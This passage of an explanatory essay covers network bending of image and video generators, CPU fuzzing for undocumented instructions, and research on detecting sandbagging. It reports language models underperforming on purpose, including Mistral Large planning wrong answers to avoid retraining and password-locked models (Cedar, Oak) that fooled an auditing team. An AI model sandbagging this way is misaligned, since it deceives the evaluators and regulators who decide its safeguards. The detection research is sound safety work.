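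So a local bend tended to do very little, and a broad one distorted the whole picture, with only a narrow range of useful edits in between. *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending* (2023) describes something similar in a much simpler generator trained only on butterflies. After the researchers inserted small trainable networks between its layers, the outline of a butterfly remained visible to varying degrees. Cole and Grierson do not present their findings as general laws. They studied one small model with one set of generation settings, and the people who built the tool also judged the results. But they used several prompts and starting points, so the main patterns are unlikely to be accidents of a single video.

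### Bending while the model runs

Someone who circuit-bends a toy hears the result immediately, but users of the first AttentionBender had to wait for each video. *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, June 2026) presents a version that generates about 15 frames a second on a single graphics card and responds to sliders. Users can also alter every main component of each layer by injecting noise, amplifying activations or cutting off weak ones. They can target a single neuron in a layer's feed-forward part, which transforms each patch separately.

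This brings the experience closer to circuit bending, but the search is far larger. The small Wan model has 30 layers with about 8,960 of these neurons each, roughly 269,000 in total. At two seconds each, trying every neuron at one setting would take six days without a break. Trying every pair would take about 2,300 years, so someone bending a video model, unlike someone bending a small toy, has to choose where to look.

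One demonstration seems to conflict with the earlier finding about single words. With the prompt "a purple tulip flower", turning down the words "purple tulip" changed the flower's colour and shape but not the rest of the composition. The results probably differ because the first study mostly moved a word's influence to another place, while this demonstration reduces it everywhere. The demonstration also changes two of the prompt's four words. Another experiment added the same amount of noise to early, middle and late layers, and the effects ranged from coarse geometry to fine texture.

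During live bending, the model saves time by reusing stored activations from earlier frames, which can mute or override a new bend. A user who moves a slider and sees no change might therefore wrongly conclude that the neuron is unimportant. The tool has a button that clears the stored activations, but using it makes coherent videos shorter.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier present a plugin for ComfyUI, a program in which users build an image generator's workflow by connecting boxes. The plugin displays the model as an expandable tree, and users pick a layer and attach an operation such as rotation or added noise. They can bend the network that removes noise during image generation, the one that converts between pixels and a compressed format, and the numerical form of the prompt. They can also view a layer's activations without changing them, much as Collins's telephone pickup lets a person listen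 to a circuit.

### Artists who have only inputs

Makers of commercial video generators such as Sora and Veo offer artists little more than a prompt box. *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material* (Broad, 2024), a short guide to hacking generative models, distinguishes four kinds of intervention: altering a network's inputs, its weights, its training, or its computation as it runs. Broad's example of altered weights is Klingemann's *Neural Glitch*. For altered training, he describes his own *(un)stable equilibrium*, in which two image generators learned by imitating each other, with no training images. Network bending alters the computation. Artists who cannot open the model can alter only its inputs, and Broad gives three examples of this.

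For *Introspections*, Philipp Schmitt used ready-made models that turn photographs into line drawings and drawings into photographs. He gave them blank images and fed each output back into the same model. The first results were also blank, but after many rounds detailed patterns appeared.

Feedback can produce this effect. If a model returns a blank image with an error of a thousandth of full brightness, too faint to see, and each further pass makes the error 1.5 times as large, then after 17 more passes the error has grown almost a thousandfold and covers nearly the full range from black to white. An amplifier howls for the same reason when its output leaks back into its input, and this may be what happened in Ghazala's desk drawer. The blank image contained no detail, so the patterns must come from the model or the software around it. Repetition picks out whatever the model amplifies most,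 which could be something that hardly matters when it processes an ordinary photograph once, so Broad goes a little too far in seeing the patterns as a view of the model's internal operations.

Eryk Salvaggio asked image generators for pictures of "Gaussian noise", the random speckle that they start from. Broad remarks that, ironically, they are very bad at producing it. One possible explanation is that a diffusion model learns to remove noise, so a finished picture of noise is the opposite of what it is trained to produce. Another is that the training images may have included few pictures with that caption. A third is that many generators work in a compressed format, and compression tends to lose random detail. Salvaggio's pictures are consistent with all three. Someone with the model's weights could begin to distinguish between these explanations in a minute by putting real noise through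 the compression step alone and checking whether it comes back intact. Users can't run that step separately from the prompt box.

The best-known of these works is Loab, a figure that Steph Maj Swanson found in 2022 while using negative prompts, which steer a generator away from a description. She asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got what looked like a skyline logo with garbled lettering. When she asked for the opposite of that logo, she got Loab, a woman who kept appearing in later images. Broad calls her an example of "hidden representations buried deep" in these models.

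The usual way of steering an image generator makes her less mysterious. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once without the prompt ($\epsilon_0$) and once with it ($\epsilon_p$), and then combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + w\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0)$$

A positive $w$ pushes the picture towards the prompt. With $w = -1$, the result is $2\epsilon_0 - \epsilon_p$, which pushes the picture away from it. "The opposite of a logo" is therefore a definite direction in the model, and following it produces some picture, even though the English phrase doesn't suggest a particular woman. If the same negative prompt repeatedly gives the same face, that is no stranger than the prompt "lighthouse" repeatedly giving lighthouses.

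Swanson's experiment establishes that a generator can produce a consistent figure that nobody described. To test whether Loab is also unusually persistent, someone would have to generate images from hundreds of unrelated negative prompts, count how often she appears, and compare this with other figures found in the same way. Broad's account includes no such count. Loab's reputation as something lurking in the model rests on a striking picture and the story of how Swanson found it.

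### Does intervening lead to understanding?

Most of these tools come with the claim that bending a model helps people understand it. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier say they demonstrate how artists can develop an intuition for each component, but they present only the plugin and some example images and don't test what any artist learned. Cole and colleagues describe a growing "material intimacy" with the model, a feel for how its layers and neurons shape the video, but they still plan to study this formally with artists and to measure what the different layers do. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026), by contrast, collects reflections from four artists who worked with neural audio models. They stress trial and error, and one finds his way of composing hard to explain to anyone who has not tried it. These reports are sincere, but people can feel that they understand a machine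 when they do not.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier value an explanation insofar as it helps artists get the results they want, and do not require a full account of the model. By that standard, the artworks are enough evidence of understanding. Collins holds his readers to a stricter standard, prediction, when he has them swap a clock resistor and check that the pitch moves in the expected direction.

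Some of the work partly meets the stricter standard. Cole and Grierson had thought that slightly disturbing an attention map might reduce the video to noise, but after thousands of bends they found that it did not. They can now predict which way a shift will move a scene, though not whether the subject will survive it. In the church model, a second kind of bend overturned the conclusion suggested by the first. Both discoveries depended on trying many interventions and comparing them with an unaltered result, so a person who moved a few sliders until something beautiful happened would probably have missed them.

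To test this directly, one group of artists could spend a few hours bending a model while another group used only prompts, and then both could predict the effects of bends that neither had seen. If the first group did no better, the intimacy would be mostly a feeling. Testing both groups on a second model would also be useful, since an intuition about Wan might not apply to other models.

People who have only a chat window also develop craft knowledge. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2025), Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people who try to make language models fail, some as a job and some for fun. Curiosity and enjoyment were strong motives, along with some concern about the harm the models could do. They worked largely by hand, without malicious aims, and relied heavily on one another's discoveries. The researchers compare their attitude to that of alchemists,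 who also had many recipes but no settled theory. Interviews are good evidence of why people do this and how they share what they find, but they cannot show whether the explanations these people share are correct.

Recipes for bending an open model can be repeated more exactly than Ghazala's charts, because every copy of a set of published weights is identical. If one person records the layer, the operation, its strength and the random starting point, another can reproduce the bend almost exactly. Kotowski and Font make use of this with a "Bending Log", where performers record their interventions to reuse in other performances and even on other models. A recipe for a chat product may stop working, because the provider can change the model or the system prompt without changing the product's name.

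## Adding noise to a model's weights to find concealed ability

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it is able to. Testers can look for this by adding random noise to the model's weights, running the test again, and checking whether the model does better than usual. Like artists who bend circuits, they make changes without knowing what the effect will be, but they judge the result by a score instead of by eye or ear. Companies and governments rely on tests of dangerous abilities when they decide how to release and regulate models, so a sandbagging model could end up with weaker safeguards than it needs.

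Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding a small random number to each of a model's weights. They call this noise injection, and other researchers call it fuzzing. Klingemann also altered weights at random for *Neural Glitch*, but his aim was to make pictures. The method is more like running a toy on a weak battery than touching two points of its circuit with a wire, because the noise affects the whole model at once and the experimenter doesn't choose where the damage occurs. Unlike with a weak battery, anyone who has the same weights and the same seed (the starting number for the random generator) can repeat the result exactly.

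### Why damage can raise a score

Training adjusts a model's weights over a very long time, so a random change seems far more likely to make the model worse than better. An honest model should get steadily worse as the noise grows. A sandbagging model also has to detect that it should hold back, and then give a worse answer than it could have given. If the noise disrupts this process before it does much harm to the model's knowledge, the score goes up. With still more noise, the model loses that knowledge too, and the score comes down again.

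Tice and colleagues use Gaussian noise, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Its size is σ, and about two-thirds of the random numbers fall between −σ and σ. They increased σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and gave the model the same test at every step. (Beyond 0.01, the models became incoherent.) They did this five times with fresh noise, because any one sample may miss the machinery that matters, so a complete test means running the benchmark about 500 times. The result is the improvement ratio,

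$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy under noise. Here are some invented scores on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Noise level σ | Honest model, best of five | Sandbagging model, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 81 | 45 |
| 0.002 | 78 | 68 |
| 0.005 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 25 |

The honest model has a ratio of 81/80, or about 1.01, and the sandbagging model has a ratio of 68/40, or 1.70. At the highest noise level, both models perform at chance. The noise never brings the sandbagging model up to 80 because it also does some damage, but 68 is enough to reveal the model's concealed ability.

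The ratio is slightly too high for every model. It can hardly fall below 1, because the smallest amount of noise changes almost nothing, and taking the best of many runs selects for lucky scores. Suppose a model that isn't concealing any ability reliably gets 70 of the 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the other ten are so borderline that any noise gives it an even chance on each. If it normally gets five of those ten right, it scores 75. The best of 50 noisy runs will typically be 78 or 79, a ratio of 1.04 or 1.05, even though the noise hasn't made the model any better at the questions.

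### The first results

Tice and colleagues tested eight models, the largest of which was Mistral Large, with about 120 billion weights. Their benchmarks covered school science (AI2), general knowledge and problem solving (MMLU), hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (WMDP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). In most of the experiments, the prompt simply told the model to get questions wrong. They report a statistically significant rise in all 17 pairs of a model and a benchmark in this setting. (Their results list 18 such pairs, and the sandbagging ratio is the higher one in each.)

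| Model and benchmark | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, WMDP | Instruction in the prompt | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | Instruction in the prompt | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Instruction in the prompt | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | Training, unless a password is present | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | A note about the consequences of doing well | 1.075 | 1.515 |

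Across all the experiments, the highest ratio for an honest model was 1.143 and the lowest for a sandbagging one was 1.178, so the two groups were separated by only 0.035. A single sweep with one noise sample per level exceeded the honest version's highest ratio 82% of the time overall, including 61% of the time for Llama-3 8B and 100% for a Mistral model with a password. If five sweeps are independent and each has a 61% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time. Tice and colleagues also trained a small classifier to label models from their ratios, which was right about 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

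The very large ratios partly reflect low starting scores. No model can score above 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means that Phi-3-medium started below 10%, while random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%. A model that starts at 7% would reach a ratio of 3.6 if the noise just made it guess at random. Guessing can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. It also can't explain much of a control experiment with Llama-3 8B, which normally gets about 75% on the science questions but was told to get at most a certain percentage right. Noise raised its accuracy by more than 10% for every target below 70%, whereas guessing would have lowered the score at the higher targets.

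In the most realistic experiment, the researchers prompted Mistral Large to perform its best. Before each question, they included a developer's note that if the model scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would train its arithmetic knowledge away. Its accuracy on 30 school problems dropped to 66.6%, and in some of its written reasoning it openly planned a wrong answer to stay under the threshold. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and their reasoning did not mention the note. This is good evidence that noise can reveal sandbagging that no one asked for, but it is a single case and a fragile one, because the sandbagging also stopped without any noise when the researchers removed a phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

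### An auditing game

Nobody was trying to defeat the test in these experiments. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), FAR.AI (a research non-profit) and Anthropic set up a harder test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

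The red team trained two models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a hidden password. To prove that the ability was still there, the researchers required each of these models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models did not conceal any ability but had peculiarities meant to attract suspicion. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, computer security challenges and tic-tac-toe.

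In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each honest model was.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
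|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, occasionally switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the security test, with odd phrasing | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. (The scoring rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence.)

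Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Yew really was weak, because the layers added to pad it did nothing, but its ordinary failures looked suspicious for a model of its size. The team also tried 16 system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, which they expected not to help an honest model. The irrelevant prompts often did help honest models, and no pattern in the results separated these models from the ones concealing ability.

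Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, worked better. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests. But they also reacted to the double negatives that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

Training gave different results. For each test, the team looked for a question that the model consistently got wrong and Anthropic's Claude Opus consistently got right. It then trained the model on Claude's answer to that question, up to 64 times, and reran the whole test. Cedar rose from 75% to 92% on general reasoning and from 31% to 59% on the security test. With the password it scored 90% and 58%, so training on one example per test had recovered all of its hidden ability.

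The blue team now classified Cedar and Maple correctly but no longer Oak, so it got two of the five models right. It had no time to train any model on the security test, the only test on which Oak's ability was concealed, and training Oak on other tests did not improve its score on that one. When the researchers trained Oak on the security test after the game, its score rose from 28% to 64%. Oak scores only 41% with the password, so more than half of that gain must have been ordinary improvement from training.

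Honest models improved in the same way. Baobab went from 55% to 65% on the science questions, and an honest reference model went from 61% to 71% on general reasoning. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the task before measuring a dangerous ability. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the model was sandbagging, which matters for deciding how far to trust it elsewhere.

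One blue team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate. In an easier trial game, the same kind of team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and did not accuse any honest models. The result is also specific to passwords, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock.

### Why the effect shrank

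The blue team did not use noise during the game. After the answers were known, the researchers tried it on Cedar and Oak, with and without their passwords, but not on the three honest models. They put the noise into small add-on matrices instead of changing every weight directly. To check this version, they ran it on models instructed to underperform and typically got ratios of about 2.

On the tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, the average ratio was only 1.094, compared with 1.038 on the other tasks. The difference is probably real (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If they follow a bell curve, a random sandbagged task has a higher ratio than a random other task only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. The average for sandbagged tasks is also below the 1.143 that Tice and colleagues measured for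 an honest Llama. On these models, the rise is clearly not distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without an honest model for comparison, although Tice and colleagues had argued that it would be.

Part of the reason is that Cedar and Oak had far less room to improve than the password-trained models that Tice and colleagues used. The red team chose a believable weaker model to imitate, so Cedar and Oak started from respectable scores. Cedar's ratio would be only 1.20 if its general reasoning score rose from 75% to the full 90%. Across the five combinations of model and test where the password made a difference of more than five points, the average ratio would be about 1.48 with complete recovery. The models that Tice and colleagues used had ratios of 3.12 and 5. Since scores can't exceed 100%, those models must have started at or below 32% and 20%.

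But 1.094 is well short of 1.48, so the noise recovered less of the hidden ability too. One plausible reason is that noise easily disrupts following an instruction to fail, so a slightly damaged model may return to its default of answering correctly. Cedar gives the worse answer by default and needs a password to give the better one. Another plausible reason is that the tests were harder. Tice and colleagues had warned that difficult tasks may depend on fragile abilities, which noise could destroy as early as it destroys the sandbagging. The experiments don't separate these explanations. A first step would be to train copies of one model to imitate weaker models of different strengths, then add the same noise to every copy.

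Taylor and colleagues found that the improvement ratio tended to be higher on tasks where the model had fallen further below the original model from which the red team made it (r = 0.74). The relationship was about the same with the password as without it. This is the most damaging result for noise as a detector, because it suggests that noise finds tasks on which a model is doing worse than it could, whatever the cause. For example, the training that created Oak's sandbagging might also have accidentally harmed its performance elsewhere, and the test would react to both. Researchers have also tried noise on models trained to keep secrets, without clear benefit.

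### Honest models improve too

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise should substantially improve an honest model only in very rare cases. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that it often does. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The proportion of random changes that improved a model's score increased with the model's size, and on some tasks most of the changes helped. A change that helped with one task tended to hurt others.

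Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generate thousands of noisy copies, keep the best 50 or so and combine their answers by vote. This raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. They select the copies on one set of questions and test them on another, so the kind of luck in the coin-toss example doesn't explain the gain.

Gan and Isola think these models had probably not been sandbagging, mainly because noise also substantially improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B. Its training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform. They also found that, when a strict program marked the answers, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement on GSM8K came from questions that the model had already solved but had answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Anyone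 who uses noise to look for sandbagging should therefore mark answers leniently, to avoid mistaking a change in format for a hidden ability.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for the remaining gains. They added one list of numbers to the running total at each layer, kept the lists the same for every input, and trained only those lists. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard training method that adjusts roughly a hundred times as many numbers. They conclude that a model already contains much of the skill it needs for a task and only has to be moved in the right direction. If so, some random changes will happen to move it part of the way. This would also explain why one demonstration helped honest models so much in the auditing game.

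These results don't quite contradict the earlier ones. Tice and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.000 to 1.047 for an honest Llama with 70 billion weights, but they did not search through thousands of noise samples or combine the best ones. They also found that sandbagging models kept recovering more ability as the number of samples rose from five to 100. A bigger search also gives honest models more chances to improve, so it makes the method better at bringing out ability but probably worse at identifying which models were hiding it.

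The specialization that Gan and Isola found suggests a possible check. If a noise sample breaks a general tendency to hold back, scores should rise on several tests at once, whereas noise that improves an honest model's score on one test should usually lower its scores on others. This check might help with a model like Cedar, but it would not help with Oak, which was holding back on a single test.

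### Replacing blind noise with a targeted edit

A more precise intervention can recover far more. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made three models with 7 to 8 billion weights sandbag in four different ways. For each one, they recorded the running total at every layer on 40 questions, once while the model was answering honestly and once while it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, $v$. They then let the model sandbag and changed only its position along that direction, at one layer:

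$$h \mapsto h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the running total, $v$ has length 1, and $t$ is the average honest position. For example, using vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, if $h = (3, 5)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $t = 7$, the result is $(7, 5)$, so only the position along $v$ changes.

For three of the four kinds of sandbagging, this edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The choice of layer matters because, in Tan and colleagues' account, early layers encode an intention to sandbag and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit would then fail if it came early enough to be overwritten or after the answer was determined. The edit failed at every layer for the fourth kind, which changes many layers at once. A second technique, which replays stored activations from the password, worked on that kind too.

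Tan and colleagues' method resembles Collins's search for the clock resistor, while adding noise is more like sweeping the whole board with a wire. Noise disturbs every weight, and only part of that disturbance affects the direction that matters. But Tan and colleagues could find that direction only because they had examples of the same model answering honestly, which they got by supplying the password or removing the cue to sandbag. An outside auditor who could do that would already know that the model was sandbagging. The main advantage of noise is that it needs no such examples.

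Both approaches require access to the model's internals. Tice and colleagues call theirs "grey-box", which here means that the experimenter must be able to change the weights but doesn't have to see them. A provider could therefore run the test for an auditor, who would supply a noise level and a seed and receive the model's answers. Users can't add noise to the weights through a chat window. Some programming interfaces let them make the choice of tokens more random, but that randomness is applied after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so it doesn't change the weights. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) also notes that noise injection needs the weights, and instead examines which answer positions a sandbagging model favours when the options change order. This method only requires being able to send the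 model multiple-choice questions.

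## Undocumented instructions in sealed processors

A processor's circuits lie inside a sealed package that its owner can't in practice open, and on a modern chip they are far too small to touch with a wire. But the owner can run any program on the processor, so an investigator can give it instructions that the manual doesn't mention and watch what happens. Home-computer programmers did this by hand in the early 1980s, and security researchers now do it with programs that search systematically.

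An instruction is a short string of bytes that makes the processor perform one small operation, such as loading a number from memory or adding two numbers. A byte has 256 possible values, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. On simple chips, the first byte, called the opcode, selects the operation, and any further bytes supply details such as a memory address. An undocumented opcode is one that the chip executes but the manual doesn't list.

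### Why chips execute codes missing from the manual

The 6502, the processor in the Apple II, has 151 official opcodes, which leaves 105 byte values without an official meaning. Many of these "illegal opcodes" do something useful. *Extra Instructions*, Shepherd's 1983 article in the magazine COMPUTE!, lists 41 new instructions. For example, opcode AF loads the same number into two of the chip's registers (small internal stores), A and X. Doing this officially takes two instructions, and Shepherd estimates that AF saves one byte and two clock cycles.

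AF works because of a shortcut in the chip's decoder. The decoder consists of 130 lines, and each line switches on when certain bits of the opcode have the right values, whatever the other bits are. In simplified form, with question marks for the bits that a line ignores:

| Opcode | Bits | Line that loads A (101011?1) | Line that loads X (1010111?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD (official) | 10101101 | On | Off |
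| AE (official) | 10101110 | Off | On |
| AF (unofficial) | 10101111 | On | On |

The lines check only enough bits to tell the official opcodes apart, and AF happens to satisfy both.

Shepherd inferred a rule from what his opcodes did, which was that each one executes the two opcodes before it. The rule fits most of his table, but he could see that it was not the real mechanism. The chip would have to select whether to run the two operations together or in turn, and he thought the 6502 was too simple for that. Two opcodes did not fit the rule at all. They seemed to combine a register with the number 4, and he couldn't explain where the 4 came from. Programmers later worked out that the chip uses the upper byte of the address in the instruction, plus one. That byte is 3 in one of his examples, so the 4 probably came from the addresses he happened to use in testing.

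Like Ghazala's bending charts, these opcodes may not work on a different version of the hardware. According to NESdev Wiki's *CPU unofficial opcodes* page, most chips of the original type handle them the same way, with slight differences for the less stable opcodes, but later versions made with a different process, CMOS, handle them completely differently.

Shirriff (2023), in *Undocumented 8086 instructions, explained by the microcode*, found similar leftovers in the Intel 8086, the ancestor of today's PC processors. Opcodes 60 to 6F duplicate 70 to 7F because the decoder ignores the bit that separates them. The chip also has an official instruction that splits a number into decimal digits. Its second byte is supposed to be 10, because the designers had no easy way to store that constant inside the chip. If a programmer puts 8 there, the chip splits the number into base-8 digits instead.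 Shirriff points out that documenting this behaviour would have obliged Intel to test it and keep supporting it.

Makers also keep some functions private on purpose. Opcode D6 has been in Intel's chips since the 8086, but Intel did not mention it until 2017. Shirriff thinks it was probably a trap for copiers, since finding the same secret instruction in a rival's chip would have been evidence of copying. Intel did sue NEC, but NEC's chip did not have the instruction. The 80286's LOADALL instruction fills all the registers from a 102-byte block of memory and skips the usual protection checks. According to Intel's *Undocumented iAPX 286 Test Instruction*, the company's test programs used it to set up the chip quickly. OS/2 Museum's *Curious Instructions* adds that every production 286 had LOADALL, although only a confidential document described it.

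Programmers came to rely on undocumented opcodes, so a new chip without them could seem faulty. From the early 1980s, Intel's processors had enough transistors to block unused opcodes and raise an "undefined instruction" error. This error later helped people search for the remaining undocumented instructions, because it shows whether the chip recognizes a given string of bytes.

### Finding instructions by their length

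Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, presented sandsifter, a program that searches x86 processors, the family descended from the 8086. An x86 instruction can be from 1 to 15 bytes long, so in the worst case there are

$$256^{15} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$$

strings to try. At a billion a second, this would take about three billion times the age of the universe, while a toy's board with 1,770 pairs of points takes an evening. Random choices would cover almost none of the space. Generating only strings that fit the manual's format would be quicker, but it would miss the undocumented instructions.

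Sandsifter instead observes how many bytes the processor reads as one instruction. It starts with 15 zeros, measures the length, and adds one to the last byte of the instruction. If the length changes, or the chip raises a different error, the search continues from the new last byte. When it has tried all 256 values of a byte, it moves back to the byte before. The first steps go like this:

| Bytes tried | Length | Byte that the search changes next |
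|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | 2 | Second |
| 00 01, then 00 02 and 00 03 | 2 | Second |
| 00 04 00 | 3 | Third |
| 00 04 01, and so on to 00 04 04 | 3 | Third |
| 00 04 05 00 00 00 00 | 7 | Seventh |

The last four bytes of the seven-byte instruction are part of a memory address. Together they have about 4.3 billion possible values, but changing them doesn't change the instruction's length, so the search varies each byte separately, which takes about a thousand tries. Shortcuts like this cut the whole search to about 100 million candidates.

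The processor doesn't report an instruction's length, so Domas devised a way to measure it. An operating system divides memory into pages and can block the processor from executing code on any of them. Sandsifter puts the first byte of a candidate instruction at the end of a permitted page and the rest on a blocked one. If the processor needs another byte, it raises an error that gives the address of the boundary. Sandsifter then shifts the candidate back by one byte and tries again until that error stops. The number of bytes then on the permitted page is the instruction's length.

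The type of error shows whether the instruction exists. A meaningless string causes an undefined-instruction error, whereas an instruction reserved for the operating system causes a permission error. An ordinary program can therefore detect instructions it isn't allowed to run.

Domas calls the search exhaustive, which is fair for the forms an instruction can take but not for everything the chip might do with them. Sandsifter treats a byte as unimportant if changing it affects neither the instruction's length nor the error it produces. If an instruction did something special for just one of the 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit address, the search would almost certainly miss it.

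### What sandsifter found

Sandsifter compares the chip's behaviour with what a disassembler, a program that translates bytes into named instructions, predicts. Domas used one called Capstone, assuming that its developers had worked from the processor manuals. If the chip executes an instruction that Capstone doesn't recognize, the instruction is probably undocumented. If the instruction's length on the chip differs from the length Capstone gives, Capstone probably has a bug. A person still has to check, because faults in the chip can produce the same results.

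Domas tested nine processors but left one unnamed because its maker had not yet had time to respond. He reports undocumented instructions in all the major ones, but many of those he lists look harmless. Intel's December 2016 manual listed some of them as reserved instructions that do nothing, although the Core i7 he tested dated from 2012. He suspected that others, including two that begin with F6 and F7, duplicated official instructions. Shirriff found the same two duplicates in the 8086, where they exist because the decoder ignores a bit. The Core i7 may have inherited them, since x86 chips keep even instructions that nobody uses any more.

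The disassemblers had more serious problems. In 64-bit programs, Intel's chips ignore a certain prefix before a jump and read four more bytes, but most disassemblers read only two. After that, the disassembler and the chip start instructions at different bytes, much as a Speak & Spell loses its place when it misreads a frame. AMD's chips do apply the prefix, which probably explains the mistake. The emulator QEMU, which imitates a processor, made the same mistake even when imitating an Intel chip, so a program could behave harmlessly in QEMU and differently on real hardware.

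Sandsifter also found faults in the chips. On the unnamed processor, one instruction from an ordinary program appeared to freeze the whole machine under three Linux kernels and two Windows kernels. Some AMD chips raised the undefined-instruction error before they had read the whole instruction, contrary to AMD's specification. In March 2017, AMD changed its manual to allow this.

Whether an instruction counts as undocumented also depends on which documents the searcher consults. Domas listed DB E0 and DB E1 as undocumented on chips from Intel, AMD and VIA. Grysztar (2017), in *Processor fuzzing*, recognized them as instructions of the 8087, an old Intel chip that handled arithmetic for the 8086. Such oversights are easy to make. Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024), in *libLISA*, count 4,700 pages describing what instructions do in Intel's reference manual, which grows by about 100 pages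 a year. Their tool builds a description of each processor from its behaviour, without using disassemblers. It also found undocumented instructions by comparing five x86 machines.

### Comparing chips with one another

RISC-V is an open instruction standard that any company can build into a chip. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) ran the same short sequences of instructions on eight RISC-V processors from three makers and investigated when one chip's result differed from the majority. This method relies only on the rule that chips built to the same standard should agree, so it needs no model of the correct answer.

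It found a serious flaw, GhostWrite, within the first second. On two processors from the Chinese company T-Head, the C910 and C920, a malformed instruction for storing data writes straight to physical memory, bypassing the system that keeps programs out of each other's data. The researchers noticed the flaw because another T-Head chip stopped the program for using a forbidden address and the C910 did not. They made it public in August 2024, and InfoQ covered it that month in *GhostWrite Vulnerability in C910 and C920 RISC-V CPUs* (2024). The remedy is to switch off the chip's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, but this slows memory copying on the C910 by up to 33%.

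A majority vote among chips can mislead, because most of them could share a mistake and a chip that disagrees could be right. CISPA, the German research centre behind the work, explains that RISC-V has no central registry of the instructions chip makers add, so two chips may use the same code for different instructions. Some instructions also give varying results for harmless reasons, such as reading a counter, so Thomas and colleagues exclude any instruction whose result differs between cores of the same chip.

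RISCover picks instructions at random, without using instruction length or any similar signal to guide its search. It favours instructions that are rare in real software, judging rarity from 1.36 billion instructions in 84,164 software packages. It also tests sequences of instructions, which sandsifter does not. One T-Head chip freezes only after a particular combination of instructions, so testing them one at a time would have missed the fault. On a SiFive chip, RISCover found 41,943,072 undocumented codes, which seem to be duplicates that the decoder lets through, as on the 8086.

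T-Head's published design for the C910 leaves out the vector instructions, so studying it would not have revealed GhostWrite. Thomas and colleagues conclude that chips need testing from outside even when their source is public.

*InstrSem* (Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) automates the next step, working out what a newly found instruction does, which Shepherd did by hand. The program runs an instruction from many starting states and looks for a compact formula that explains each change. It then alters individual bits of the instruction's code to learn which ones select a register or supply a number. On LA64, the instruction set of Loongson's processors, it worked out 136 instructions within 77 hours, covering just over a billion codes. Because it varies the starting state systematically, it is less likely to mistake one test value for a constant, as Shepherd probably did with his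 4.

### Would the same search work on a language model?

Sandsifter saves so much time because it can search one byte at a time. A similar search for a two-token trigger in the larger gpt-oss model would need about 402,000 inputs and take seven minutes instead of 15 months. But this works only if the first correct token noticeably changes the output before the second is added. Token probabilities could reveal such a change if the interface provides them, but they won't help if the trigger has no effect until it is complete.

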